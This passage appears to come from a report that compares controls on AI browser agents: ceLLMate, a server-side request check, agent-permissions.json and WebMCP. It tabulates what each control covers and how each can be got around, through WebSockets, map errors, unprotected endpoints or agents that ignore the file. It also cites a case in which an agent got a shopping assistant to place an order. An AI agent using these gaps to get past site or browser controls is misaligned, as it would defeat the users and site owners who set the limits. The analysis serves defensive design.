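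There is much less sign of adoption for agent-permissions.json. LLMBase does not list it among the standards it tracks, and the project's own page, the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json*, described it as unfinished. A2WF proposes a similar, competing file called siteai.json, and *AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) proposes another. Agent makers have little reason to support any of these formats until more websites choose one.

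### How completely each check mediates

| Check | What it covers | What can get around it | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate | HTTP requests from the agent's browser session | WebSockets, errors in the map and misuse of an allowed action | The user or browser maker, and someone to map each website |
| Hossen's server check | Every request to a protected endpoint | Unprotected endpoints and agents the server does not recognize | The website and whoever supplies the envelope |
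| agent-permissions.json | Actions by agents that follow the file | Any agent that ignores it | The website and the agent's maker |
| WebMCP | Calls to a website's named tools | Ordinary clicks and typing | The website, the browser maker and the agent's maker |

Hossen's check comes closest to complete mediation for a single action, because the action cannot happen until the server checks it. This could matter in a case like Zenity's, where Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place an order. The only request visible in the browser might be a chat message to Amazon, so ceLLMate could miss the order unless Amazon's map covered such messages. The server could still catch the order if the assistant and the order button used the same protected endpoint.

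ceLLMate covers far more of what an agent does, including requests to read pages and visits to unrelated websites. It also needs less cooperation from the agent's maker, since it works outside the agent. For an order or a change to an account, the two checks could work together, with the browser limiting the task as a whole and the server checking the details of the most serious actions.

The other two proposals help agents understand a website and could make enforcement easier, but they do not reliably restrict agents. Meng and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many websites would soon offer tools for agents, but Shopify later added such tools to all its Liquid storefronts. A company that runs many similar shops could probably supply ceLLMate's maps in the same way.

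WebMCP and ceLLMate are also compatible. Chrome's developers hope that most WebMCP tools will call a site's existing code, according to *Intent to Experiment*. If they do, the `place_order` tool and the order button should send the same request to the shop, and ceLLMate could block both with one rule.
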